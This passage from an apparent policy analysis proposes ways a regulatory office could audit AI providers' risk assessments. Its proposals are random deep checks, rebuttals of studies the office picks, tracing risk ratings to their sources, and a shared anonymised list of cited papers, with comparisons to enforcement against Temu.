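These cases give the most support to random deep checks. The Commission learned most about Temu from independent tests of the products, and outsiders found the pesticide gaps by repeating the work. If the Office checked one assessment in ten, a provider with four compulsory risks and two reports a year would have a 57% chance of at least one check each year. The Office can deal with vague claims by choosing the risk itself and asking what the provider knew about it, whatever the Model Report says. At least some checks also have to be random, because a provider can guess which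 topics are in the news.

A provider's explanation of contrary evidence would be most useful if someone else picked the evidence. A company that chooses which studies to rebut will tend to choose easy ones, even if it doesn't mean to. The Office could instead send the provider three studies and ask for half a page on each. This would take the Office a few days per risk, and it wouldn't punish thorough searching, because the provider would have to answer the same three studies whether or not it had found them. It would have been useful to ask the same of the platforms that never mentioned Amnesty's research.

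Tracing evidence to decisions addresses the failure in the latest findings against Temu, which identified its high-risk products and then checked different ones. It is also the remedy that providers could most easily fake afterwards. The provider need only link each risk rating to the few sources that changed it most, and keep the dated draft it wrote before reading them. If no source changes a rating over several reports, either the company's initial estimates are very accurate or it isn't using what it reads.

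A shared evidence base would help most with the four compulsory risks, which every provider has to assess. To keep some of the benefit of separate searches, the Office could release a combined list of the published papers that providers cite in their Model Reports, without revealing who cited what. Each provider could then find papers that its competitors had cited and it had missed. This would need no new review and very little money, although providers might object that even an anonymous list could give clues about their research.
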